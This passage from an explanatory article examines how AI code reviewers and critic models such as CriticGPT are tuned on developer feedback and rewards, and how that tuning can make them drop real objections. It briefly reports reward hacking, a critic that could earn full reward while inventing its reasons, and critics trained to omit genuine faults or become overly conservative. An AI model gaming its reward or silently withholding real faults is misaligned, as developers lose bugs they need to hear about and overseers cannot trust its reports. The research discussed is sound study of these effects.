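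Users often labeled an error false when they didn't understand it. Once more than about 30% of the reports were false, people tended to ignore the tool, including its true reports. Bessey and colleagues typically chose to raise fewer false alarms, even when that meant finding fewer bugs. For many years they also left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. They could find these errors without too much difficulty, but the errors were hard to explain to many users. Users' reactions had therefore led developers to withhold reports of real and serious errors long before anyone trained a language model on ratings.

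Developers can be more receptive to minor objections when they come from a colleague. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) interviewed seven Microsoft developers and asked them to rate 145 comments, mostly on code they had recently submitted. The developers considered almost 69% of the comments at least somewhat useful. They valued reports of functional defects most, but they also rated nitpicks about indentation, naming and typos as "useful" or "somewhat useful", because fixing them helps with long-term maintenance. They saw little use in questions, praise or remarks about future work. The interviews gave developers time to think about each comment, which they may not do when trying to merge.

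The Microsoft study also tested a signal that several AI products now use, which is whether the author changes the code near a comment. When the author changed code within one line of a comment, the comment was useful 88% of the time. But such changes followed only 78% of the useful comments, so the signal misses about one in five.

### Greptile's filter

Greptile sells an AI code reviewer. In a December 2024 talk, co-founder Daksh explained how the company had dealt with its customers' biggest complaint, that the reviewer left too many comments. It would post as many as 10 on a pull request with 20 changes, and the author would start to ignore them all. The company sorted its existing comments and found that about 19% were good, 2% were wrong, and 79% were true but didn't matter to the developer. By the earlier definitions, the reviewer's precision was about 98% if precision means correctness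 and 19% if it means usefulness.

Greptile's staff first tried to reduce nitpicks by rewording the prompt, but every version that did so also reduced critical comments. Adding examples of good and bad comments made the results worse, because the model picked up superficial features of the examples. Next, they had a language model rate the severity of each comment from 1 to 10 and dropped everything below 7, but its ratings were nearly random. They concluded that teams differ in what they consider a nitpick, so the reviewer would have to learn each team's standard.

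The method that worked compares each new comment with the team's past ones. Greptile turns every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. It measures how close two embeddings *u* and *v* are by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The filter blocks a new comment if it closely resembles at least three comments that the team downvoted, unless it also resembles three that the team liked. It posts everything else. Within two weeks, the share of comments that existing users addressed rose from 19% to over 55%.

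The rule lets a comment through when a team has no clear record on the subject. Its weakness is that similarly worded comments can differ greatly in importance. Suppose a team's developers downvote three warnings about loose path checks in throwaway scripts that no attacker will ever run. A warning that `/safedir_private` gets past the check in the file function would read much like those three, so the filter could block it, and the code's author would never hear about the hole the model had found.

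### What a rising address rate can hide

Greptile's address rate rose, but it could have risen whether or not the filter removed useful comments. Suppose the reviewer drafts 100 comments, 19 of them useful, and authors act on those 19 and no others.

| | No filter | Careful filter | Careless filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 100 | 35 | 20 |
| Useful comments posted | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Useful comments lost | 0 | 0 | 8 |
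| Address rate | 19% | 54% | 55% |

The careless filter discards 8 of the 19 useful comments and still has a slightly higher rate. Daksh reports the rate but not how many useful comments the filter removed, so either column could describe what happened. The new rate might even understate the benefit, because an author who used to ignore ten comments might read three and act on a useful one they would have missed.

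A company can rule out the worst case by also reporting how many comments authors act on per pull request. Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* does this for Bugbot, the code reviewer made by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. From July 2025 to January 2026, Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the average number of bugs it reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Multiplied together, these figures show that authors went from fixing about 0.2 reported bugs per pull request to about 0.5, so the higher rate did not come from reporting fewer bugs. The figures still don't show how many real bugs Bugbot's filters removed.

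### Predicting which comments lead to a change

Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and code, trained a separate model to select which comments its AI reviewer posts. A large language model first drafts comments from the code change, its description and the related task. A much smaller model, which the company calls a comment ranker, then scores each draft from 0 to 1 to estimate how likely it is to lead to a code change. The reviewer posts only drafts that score above a threshold, which the company sets by trying different values on live users.

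Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 comments that its reviewer had posted on the company's own code. It counted a comment as a success if the code's author later changed the line it was posted on. This label resembles the signal that Bosu and colleagues tested, and it should fail in similar ways. An author may change the line for an unrelated reason, or may fix the fault in another function without changing the line.

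The ranker's only input is the text of the comment. It gives "this check can be bypassed" the same score whether the check is broken or sound, so its scores cannot reflect whether an objection is true. It can only learn which kinds of comments developers usually act on. It would therefore tend to give low scores to all 100 comments about ignored errors in the earlier example, including the 5 serious ones.

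Atlassian reports that the ranker raised the share of comments followed by a change to between 40% and 45%, without making the reviewer comment much less often. Atlassian's figure for human comments is about 45%. The company acknowledges that its earlier filters, which allowed only certain categories of comment, had improved precision but reduced recall.

The ranker also needed retraining for new readers. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few code repositories to all of them, the rate fell from about 40% to 33%, then recovered after the company retrained the ranker on the larger set of comments. The rate hardly changed when the company replaced the model that drafts the comments. Atlassian sees this stability as a strength, but it also means that the ranker filters a better drafting model's comments based on reactions to an older model's. If the new model finds a kind of fault that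 the old one never raised, the ranker's training data will contain no examples of developers fixing it.

### Other ways of deciding what to post

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI openly accepted "modestly reduced recall" for the Codex reviewer in exchange for developers' trust. Within OpenAI, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on code written by people. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive, which is much higher than the share of comments that lead to changes, perhaps because few people click the reaction buttons and those who do are unusual. At Google, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) found that only about 10% of an AI reviewer's comments received any explicit feedback,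 although developers resolved about 40%.

According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company aimed for thoroughness when it began work on the Copilot reviewer in 2024, but decided after release that "silence is better than noise". Copilot now posts no comments in 29% of its reviews, though it still averages about 5.1 comments in the rest. GitHub tunes it using thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and by checking whether developers resolve the issues it raises before merging.

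Some of the changes that Copilot doesn't comment on must be free of serious faults, but an author can't tell which. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. GitHub also describes omissions unrelated to readers' tastes. Earlier versions of the reviewer waited until the end of a review to write up their findings and often "forgot" what they had found early on, so GitHub changed it to record issues as it reads.

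Cursor's early filter relied on agreement. As Kaplan describes it, Bugbot read each change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time, and discarded any bug that only one reading had found. This removes many false alarms, because a model is less likely to make the same mistake twice. It also removes real bugs that are hard to spot. If each reading independently finds a bug with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one of the eight finds it is

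$$8q(1-q)^7$$

For an obvious bug with *q* = 0.5, this is only 3%, and the filter keeps the bug 96% of the time. For a subtle bug with *q* = 0.1, at least one reading finds the bug 57% of the time, but in two thirds of those cases only one does, and the filter discards the finding. According to InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale*, LinkedIn's system uses several independent AI reviewers and counts agreement as strong evidence, but it verifies findings that only one of them made instead of automatically dropping them.

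Cursor later replaced the eight readings with an agent that chooses where to look. The developers had needed to restrain the earlier versions, but they found this agent too cautious, so they rewrote its instructions to make it investigate every suspicious pattern and lean toward reporting problems. How readily a critic reports problems can therefore depend on its instructions and design as well as its training.

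More recently, Cursor has had Bugbot write its own rules. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it learns from three signals: downvotes, developers' replies, and comments in which human reviewers point out something Bugbot missed. Bugbot turns these into candidate rules, tests them on new pull requests, and drops a rule if developers consistently react badly. The third signal is unusual because it can teach Bugbot to raise objections it had missed. But it depends on a person noticing the fault and mentioning it, and many developers in the *Level Up!* survey said they let minor issues pass.

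Uber goes furthest in removing whole categories of comments. *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that covers over 90% of the company's code changes. A second prompt scores each draft comment, and the system drops those below a threshold that varies with the programming language and the type of comment. It then merges overlapping comments and suppresses categories that developers have seldom valued. Developers consistently gave poor ratings to comments on readability, style, minor logging changes and small speed gains, but they liked reports of bugs and missing error handling.

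Uber counts a valid comment as a false positive if it is unimportant in context, such as a remark about slow code where speed doesn't matter. Its developers also use files with badly rated comments as test cases, to check that later versions of uReview don't repeat those comments. A valid comment that annoyed someone can therefore be labeled a mistake in the test set. Some objections that uReview drops are still raised, because Uber also uses conventional style checkers for simple rules.

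### Are ignored comments false alarms?

When Cursor released Bugbot in July 2025, developers resolved 52% of the bugs it reported. Zhao writes that this indicated "the rest were false positives". If so, a filter that raises the resolution rate mostly removes false positives and loses few real bugs.

Developers addressed about 19 of every 100 Greptile comments, and only 2 of the other 81 were wrong. Zhao's interpretation, which counts every ignored comment as a false alarm, would give Greptile a false-alarm rate of 81% instead of 2%. Bugbot's ignored comments should include fewer nitpicks and a larger share of mistakes, though, because it reports bugs and filters out documentation errors.

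Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They collected 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on public Python projects and read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but nobody had marked it as resolved.

| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 114 |
| Said the code was deliberately written that way | 112 |
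| Said the comment was incorrect | 67 |
| Disputed or questioned it | 39 |
| Wanted further discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to someone else or an AI agent | 31 |
| Put it off until later | 25 |
| Accepted the fault as a trade-off | 19 |
| Said the code already dealt with it | 12 |
| Dismissed it as low in value | 11 |

The other four fitted no category. Developers called only 14% of the unresolved comments incorrect, and had accepted a larger share without marking the thread as resolved. For Cursor alone, they called 13% incorrect and accepted 21%. Some comments in other categories were also mistaken, for instance when the AI complained about intended behavior. If we add those, the comments that didn't suit the project, the outright disagreements and the faults already handled, the total rises to 207 of 470, or 44%, so even by this generous count most of the unresolved comments were not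 false alarms.

The sample is seriously limited because developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, and people have more reason to reply to a comment that is wrong or interesting than to one that is merely tedious. This may be why only 11 discussions ended with the developer dismissing the comment as low in value, whereas Greptile classed most of its comments as unwanted. The share of nitpicks could be much higher among the unanswered comments.

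### Why resolution rates disagree

A product's resolution rate can vary widely depending on who measures it and how. Zhao compared Bugbot with its competitors by having a language model judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time they merged. Cynthia and colleagues counted comments someone had marked as resolved on GitHub.

| Reviewer | Cursor's comparison | Marked as resolved | Its own company's figure |
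|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78% | 67% | 78% |
| Greptile | 63% | not studied | over 55% (2024) |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% | 73% | none given |
| Codex | 45% | 55% | 53% |

In Cursor's comparison, its own product, Bugbot, ranks first, 15 points ahead of the next. Copilot ranks well behind Bugbot there but ahead of it in the independent study. Cursor's result calls for caution because the company is comparing itself with rivals. The independent measure is also flawed, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Anthropic even tells users in its documentation to do this when they want to dismiss a finding. The projects also differed, and both comparisons cover only public code.

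Uber's measure has a different flaw. Its system reruns the reviewer five times on the final version of the code and counts a comment as addressed if none of the reruns produces a similar one. If the fault is still there and each run has probability *q* of finding it, the chance that all five miss it is

$$(1-q)^5$$

The chance that all five runs miss a fault is 3% if the reviewer finds it half the time, 33% if it finds it a fifth of the time, and 59% if it finds it a tenth of the time. Choudhary and colleagues say that five runs virtually eliminate missed detections, which should hold for obvious faults, but subtle faults that developers ignored could still count as fixed.

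They also report that code authors address 65% of uReview's comments but only 51% of human reviewers' comments. The human figure comes from internal audits, which counted comments that the author considered a bug and fixed in the same change. Human reviewers also ask questions and discuss designs, so the lower figure doesn't mean their criticism is worse.

A resolution rate can also reward the wrong comments even when the company measures it accurately. InfoQ reports that LinkedIn developers accepted 63.9% of a sample of 5,230 suggestions. They accepted 80% of the suggestions about logic errors, 43.5% of those about refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), and only 40.6% of those about security. If LinkedIn suppressed its least accepted categories, it would drop security before the other two. Some of the security suggestions may have been wrong or irrelevant, but others may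 have been correct and laborious to carry out.

Cynthia and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers resolved or acknowledged about 74% of comments on maintainability, such as naming and documentation, and 67% of comments on functional defects. The rate was 75.5% for comments with a ready-made code change and 64.6% for those without one. A critic tuned on these reactions might therefore keep comments about missing docstrings, which the author can fix with one click, and drop comments about bugs that take an afternoon to fix. Tuning had the opposite effect at Greptile and Uber, where it removed nitpicks. Which objections disappear depends on how a company defines success and how much work each fix takes.

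### Comments by people and by early AI tools

The largest gap between human and AI comments appears in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a study of tools that projects can add to GitHub's automation system. The researchers compared 4,486 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 human comments on the same projects in the same periods. They used language models to check whether each comment made a specific request and whether the code's author carried it out before merging.

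Developers acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. Vague comments explain little of this difference. Among comments that made a specific request and had a clear outcome, developers acted on about 79% of the human ones and between 1% and 26% of the AI ones.

These tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so the figures are weak evidence of how good current reviewers are. They are more useful for showing how much a tool's design matters. The best tool attached its comments to particular lines, and its prompt of over 400 words told the model to avoid generalities. The most popular tool briefly asked the model to review each file and suggest any improvements. Developers acted on 12.8% of its comments when they had requested the review and 6.8% when it arrived automatically, though they may request reviews when they already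 expect problems.

Responses also varied with experience. Developers with at most 30 earlier commits (saved changes) to a project acted on 16% of the AI's specific requests, while the most experienced group acted on 3%. Experienced developers may make fewer mistakes or have less patience with a machine. In either case, a product trained mainly on its most active users' reactions could stop raising objections that newcomers would have found useful.

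### The case for posting less

Companies defend selective reviewers by arguing that an unread comment fixes nothing. They care about the share of faults that developers learn about, which is roughly the reviewer's recall multiplied by the chance that a developer reads a given comment. If a thorough reviewer names 90% of the faults but developers read only 30% of its comments, they learn about 27% of the faults. If a selective reviewer names half the faults and developers read 80% of its comments, they learn about 40%.

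The companies' experience supports the idea that people stop paying attention. Greptile's customers ignored all ten comments, Coverity's ignored a tool with too many false reports, and Choudhary and colleagues write that engineers quickly lose confidence in a reviewer that posts irrelevant suggestions. Trębacz and colleagues argue more generally that users will bypass any safeguard that is too slow or noisy. None of these companies reports an experiment that randomly varied the number of true comments and counted the bugs left after the merge, so the size of the effect is unknown.

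In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that developers closed without merging, 60.2% had mostly noisy comments, meaning that fewer than a third of the comments concerned crashes, security, design or other important matters. But the researchers identified important comments largely by keywords, and they did not check how noisy the comments were on pull requests that developers did merge. The merge rates may also differ partly because people left AI tools to review pull requests that nobody much wanted.

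Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can tolerate a fairly long list of comments if they are accurate. The company built its reviewer "for depth, not speed", and reports that the tool finds issues in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. For pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, the figures are 31% and 0.5. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it. If they react to only a tenth of the comments, as at Google, 1% of all findings would be 10% of the ones they judged.

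### Making long reviews easier to read

Several companies now try to reduce the burden on readers without removing objections, for example by labeling how serious each comment is. GitHub marks Copilot's comments as high, medium or low severity, and Anthropic's reviewer distinguishes between important bugs, nitpicks, and bugs that existed before the change. Labels could also counteract dilution, as bold red type did in the drug advertisement experiments.

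Severity labels help only if they are accurate. A serious bug labeled "low" might get less attention than one with no label. Greptile's attempt at severity labels in 2024 failed because the model's ratings were nearly random. Anthropic lets each team redefine what counts as important, since a bug that matters in a payment system may not matter in a prototype.

Grouping shortens a review by combining repeated objections. If a variable has a poor name in twelve places, Copilot now points this out once. Uber also merges overlapping comments to shorten reviews. GitHub lets developers apply a group of suggested fixes together, which saves them work in making the changes as well as in reading about them. Grouping loses little if the objections are the same, but a filter that merges comments with similar wording could hide a serious case among harmless ones.

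Other products let developers choose how selective the reviewer is. They can tell the Codex reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible. Anthropic's command for reviewing code before a pull request has effort levels, and the lowest reports only the findings the model is most confident in. Another setting removes the limit on the number of findings. For pull requests, a team can tell Anthropic's reviewer to post new nitpicks only in the first round, so that a one-line correction doesn't start another discussion of style.

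Anthropic also keeps a table of findings separate from the comments. The pull request's author can open it from the list of automatic checks and see every finding by severity, with its file and line. The author can then look at minor points without having to answer each one. The table leaves out candidate findings that the reviewer's verification step rejected.

More specific feedback could help companies tell which comments to keep. When developers close one of Copilot's comments, GitHub now lets them select "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". A thumbs-down could mean either of the last two. With separate answers, GitHub could train Copilot to avoid incorrect comments and display the ones developers won't fix less prominently. "Won't fix" is still ambiguous, since a developer might choose it for a trivial complaint or for a serious bug the team has no time to fix.

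## Training experiments on AI critics

Training can change which comments a model drafts, whereas product filters only remove comments after they are drafted. The most direct evidence comes from CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described in June 2024. It belongs to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are a poor guide to what current critics can find. But they published the raters' form and described the kinds of fault that the critic stopped reporting.

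### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

For most of the training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code side by side. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The rating form had six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

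| Question about the critique | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the inserted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | Worst | Best |

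OpenAI told the contractors to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking. The contractors' other answers therefore affected the critic's training only to the extent that they matched the contractors' overall opinions, and each contractor decided how many nitpicks were as bad as one missed bug.

Inserting a bug partly solves the problem that raters can't see omissions. The contractor knew about the bug and could tell when a critique missed it. Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug. Critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring bugs, and the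 researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model.

This protection covers only the inserted bug, however, so a critic could rank well by naming that bug and little else.

### What the training changed

OpenAI's CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than ChatGPT, which was only prompted to criticize code. By a rough extrapolation, catching as many without CriticGPT's special training would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. CriticGPT also produced fewer nitpicks and fake problems than ChatGPT, though still many more than human reviewers.

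The second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had caught. On these bugs, the trained critic was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues describe it as more conservative, with much higher precision but lower recall. They also report that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

Training made CriticGPT raise fewer objections as well as write shorter critiques. OpenAI compared critiques at four points in each model's range of lengths, from fairly short to fairly long. ChatGPT's critiques contained about 4, 5, 6 and 7 comments, and CriticGPT's contained about 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody reports how many of the comments CriticGPT left out were true.

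CriticGPT still raised minor objections. One published sample concerns a function much like the `/safedir` example. CriticGPT explained the flaw in the path check, but also complained that opening the file with `"r"` ignores users who might need to write to it, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities". The researchers acknowledge that it overstated the severity of the issues other than the path check.

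On natural bugs, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, even though unaided human reviewers made fewer comments and fewer nitpicks. This version of CriticGPT used a search to lengthen its critiques. Raters apparently accepted some tedious comments in exchange for critiques that caught more serious bugs.

### Why the critic left things out

CriticGPT may have learned to suppress true objections because raters found them tedious. Three other explanations are possible, and each accounts for some of the results.

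CriticGPT had less training than the production version of ChatGPT, which may explain its lower recall. To check this, OpenAI trained another version of ChatGPT on ordinary chat data, for a similar length of time and with similar settings. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version on natural bugs, even without the search. The gap with the production model is therefore poor evidence that critique training reduces recall overall.

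That comparison can't rule out that training suppresses minor objections, because its measure of recall covers only clear and severe problems. Suppose a critic names 4 severe and 20 minor faults before training, and 6 severe and 5 minor faults in the same programs afterward. Its measured recall rises, even though the total number of faults it names falls from 24 to 11.

The mix of bugs is another explanation, and it fits the researchers' own description best. If contractors rarely inserted a type of error, finding it could rarely help a critique rank higher, so training did little to reward the critic for continuing to look for it, whether or not raters found it tedious. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports a related problem in training a model to judge solutions to math problems. Training on an unbalanced mix of examples led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the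 task properly, while training on a balanced mix was relatively stable.

CriticGPT could still find some unfamiliar types of fault. OpenAI had it criticize ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed such answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in only 6% of cases.

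The inserted bugs were more severe, on average, than the natural ones, so the rare error types may have been mostly minor ones, which raters had also been told to dislike. The critic would drop much the same objections whether the cause was the mix of bugs or the raters' tastes, which makes the two hard to separate.

CriticGPT's rate of fake problems fell, which must explain part of its gain in precision. The remaining possibility is that it explains most of the gain, but McAleese and colleagues also count nitpicks against precision, so leaving out true but minor objections raises it too.

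The results show that training made CriticGPT more selective and that the bugs in its training data influenced what it left out. They don't show that raters' impatience caused the omissions. To test that, a developer could train two critics on the same sabotaged code, tell only one critic's raters to favor concise critiques without nitpicks, and compare how many minor seeded faults each critic names. The developer would need a separate test to learn whether a critic noticed the faults it left out.

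### A search that forces more comments

OpenAI used a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques from CriticGPT without retraining it. CriticGPT writes each comment below a quotation from the code, so a program can make it continue by opening another quotation.

1. The program opens a quotation, and the critic chooses a passage and comments on it. It does this four times, which gives four draft critiques.
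2. The reward model scores the drafts, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ends each draft, opens a new quotation, and has the critic continue each draft in four different ways.
4. The program scores the eight new drafts, keeps the best two, and continues in this way until it has completed four rounds. This gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 drafts.
5. From all 28, it selects the draft with the highest value of

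$$r + \lambda n$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages, and λ is the per-passage bonus, which the developer sets.

Suppose a draft with two comments scores 1.0. A third comment about a real bug lowers the score to 0.9, and a fourth, a nitpick, lowers it to 0.4.

| Draft | No bonus | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two comments | **1.0** | 1.6 | 2.2 |
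| Three comments | 0.9 | **1.8** | 2.7 |
| Four comments | 0.4 | 1.6 | **2.8** |

Without a bonus, the program leaves out the real bug because the reward model scores the shorter critique slightly higher. A moderate bonus makes the program include the bug, and a large one makes it include the nitpick as well.

The search generally improved CriticGPT's results on inserted and natural bugs. OpenAI's standard setting produced four comments on average, and other settings struck different balances between being comprehensive and avoiding spurious claims. The same search made ChatGPT more comprehensive but could not make it very precise. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for producing training data. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

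The search did not retrain CriticGPT, so the critic must already have been able to write some useful objections that it normally left out. Its tendency to stop early therefore caused some of the omissions. However, it may have detected those faults only when the search forced it to examine another passage, so the result doesn't prove that it had detected them earlier and left them out. McAleese and colleagues also don't report which types of error the search recovered.

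People can instead choose which of an AI critic's comments to keep. OpenAI gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting point for their own reviews. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer nitpicks and fake problems.

### Preferences without human raters

Human ratings of critiques are expensive, and *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that relying on them limits how far developers can scale up training. One alternative is to have another model compare the critiques. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024), Lan, Zhang and colleagues collected critiques from four models and had GPT-4 classify every objection by the kind of flaw in it. Each kind of flaw had a severity score, and these were added up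 for each critique. When two critiques' totals differed by more than 5 points, the one with the lower total became the preferred example.

This total does not count missing objections. If accurate objections add nothing to it, a critique with one accurate objection totals 0, while a critique with eight accurate objections and three flawed ones, each with a severity of 2, totals 6. The first becomes the preferred example, although the second identifies seven more real faults.

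Lan and colleagues included two safeguards that reduce this risk. They merged the four models' accurate objections into one comprehensive critique, gave it a total of 0, and used it as an example too. They also had four small models revise the original answer using each critique, and discarded any pair whose preferred critique did not lead to better revisions.

Training on these preferences raised GPT-4's average rating of the critic's work from 5.71 to 6.07 out of 10. Without the check on revisions, the rating fell to 4.84. However, the share of math and coding revisions that were correct hardly changed, going from 19.33% to 19.26%. A critic's ratings can therefore improve without its criticism becoming more useful, at least on these tasks.

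### Rewards for better revisions

The other alternative is to reward the critic for the revisions its critiques lead to. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, the reward depends on whether the revised program passes its tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* instead bases the reward on a judgment of whether the revised answer is better than the original, which also works for tasks without tests.

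Impatient readers don't affect a reward that depends on tests, but the critic is rewarded only for objections that change a test result. It would be rewarded for pointing out the path bug in the file function if a test tried `/safedir_private`, but never for pointing out the missing docstring. If the critic's training includes any pressure toward short output, it should therefore drop the docstring comment even though no rater complained about it.

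*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a code critic using test results and acknowledges that refactoring and documentation would require another kind of checker. The critic reduced the rate of all seven types of bug tracked, but by different amounts. The largest relative reductions were in faulty imports and uses of outside code (34%), runtime crashes (28%), and errors in data types or numerical precision (28%). The critic also flagged these types most reliably. As with CriticGPT, what a critic learns to report seems to depend partly on which faults the reward can detect.

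Rewarding a critic based on revisions can also make it too cautious. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three such rewards by training small critics on school math problems.

| Reward for the critic | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 if the revised answer is right | Too conservative |
| 1 if the revised answer is right, minus 1 if the original was right | Too conservative |
| 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right | Too aggressive |

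The first two rewards have similar effects because the critic can't change whether the original answer was right, so subtracting that answer's score doesn't change which critique is best. Under both, the critic learned to protect right answers but didn't become much better at getting wrong ones corrected. It got more wrong answers corrected under the third reward, but its critiques still led to right answers being changed to wrong ones.

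Until a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, approving every answer is the safer choice. The small model that solved the problems got about 66% of its answers right without a critic, so a critic that approves everything leaves about 66 of every 100 answers right. A more active critic might get 17 of the 34 wrong answers corrected, but that gain would disappear if it also led the model to abandon 17 of the 66 right ones.

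Xi and colleagues addressed this by first rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, and only then adding the reward for good revisions. On harder math problems, their critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 65.1% and 69.3% for two methods that based the reward only on the results of revision. The revised answers were also more accurate (48.6%, against 44.5% and 46.1%). A critic can thus become reluctant to object even when no human rates its criticism, and rewarding correct verdicts directly can reduce the problem.

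Reinforcement learning does not always shorten critics' output. *RefCritic* (2025), which also uses the quality of revisions as part of its reward, reports that one critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, and another's grew from 3,000 to 8,000. The researchers interpret this as a sign of more detailed critiques. However, these models reason at length before reaching a verdict, so some of the growth may come from longer reasoning rather than more objections.

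### Rewards for known faults

The most direct way to reward thoroughness is to score a critique against a list of verified faults. Two projects that train AI models to check mathematical proofs show how much the scoring rule matters.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. They first rewarded their critic for predicting this score, so it could earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while inventing the reasons. To prevent this, they multiplied the reward by a second score, from another model that checks whether the stated faults exist and justify the critic's score.

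This check does not penalize omissions. Its instructions require the checking model to accept an analysis that finds no faults "even if there are obvious errors". A critic that approves a fatally flawed proof still gets no reward, because it has predicted the wrong score. But once a critic has predicted the right score and named one real fault that justifies that score, it can't increase its reward by naming more faults.

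*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that does reward completeness. Experts record the first fatal error in a proof and any minor errors before it. A critic scores 1 for finding all of these errors without a significant false alarm, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing some minor ones or adding a few minor false alarms, 0.5 for a poor match with the experts' record, and 0 for the wrong verdict.

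One example is a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. The fatal error comes at the end, where the proof assumes that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also confuses two sign conventions for curvature, which is easy to fix. A critic that mentions only the fatal error earns 0.75, and one that mentions both earns 1.

The two rules give a critic different incentives to report errors. Suppose it has found the fatal error and predicted the right verdict, and it also suspects a minor error.

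| What the critic does | Reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Reward in *AdvancedMathBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it, and it is real | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions it, and it is not real | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Leaves it out, and it is real | 1 | 0.75 |
| Leaves it out, and it is not real | 1 | 1 |

Under the rule used by Shao and colleagues, the critic never gains reward by mentioning the minor error and loses reward if it is mistaken. The rule used by Kong and colleagues also relies on verified expert judgments, but it raises the critic's expected reward for mentioning the error whenever the critic is more than 50% sure it is right.

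The published results do not show whether critics responded to this difference. Shao and colleagues report that the average quality of their critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. The quality measure checks whether the stated faults are real, so it would not fall if the critic stopped mentioning minor ones. Elsewhere, they compensate for omissions by running the critic many times on the same proof, which makes it more likely that at least one run will catch a real fault.

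Kong and colleagues compared their detailed reward with a reward for the verdict alone, using 94 proofs not used in training. Before training, the model rejected 51.6% of the invalid proofs. Rewarding the verdict alone raised this to 67.3%, and the detailed reward raised it to 72.1%. The model accepted about the same share of valid proofs with either reward (65.5% and 66.1%), so the detailed reward had not simply made the critic harsher. With so few proofs, the difference between the two rewards could be due to chance.

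Developers can also adjust how readily a critic objects by changing the sizes of the rewards. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) tested a reward of 0.8 for correctly calling an answer wrong and 0.6 for correctly calling one right. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, the critic does better to call it wrong when

$$0.8p > 0.6(1-p)$$

which is true when *p* is above about 43%. With equal rewards, the threshold would be 50%. As intended, the trained critic became more inclined to reject answers when unsure.

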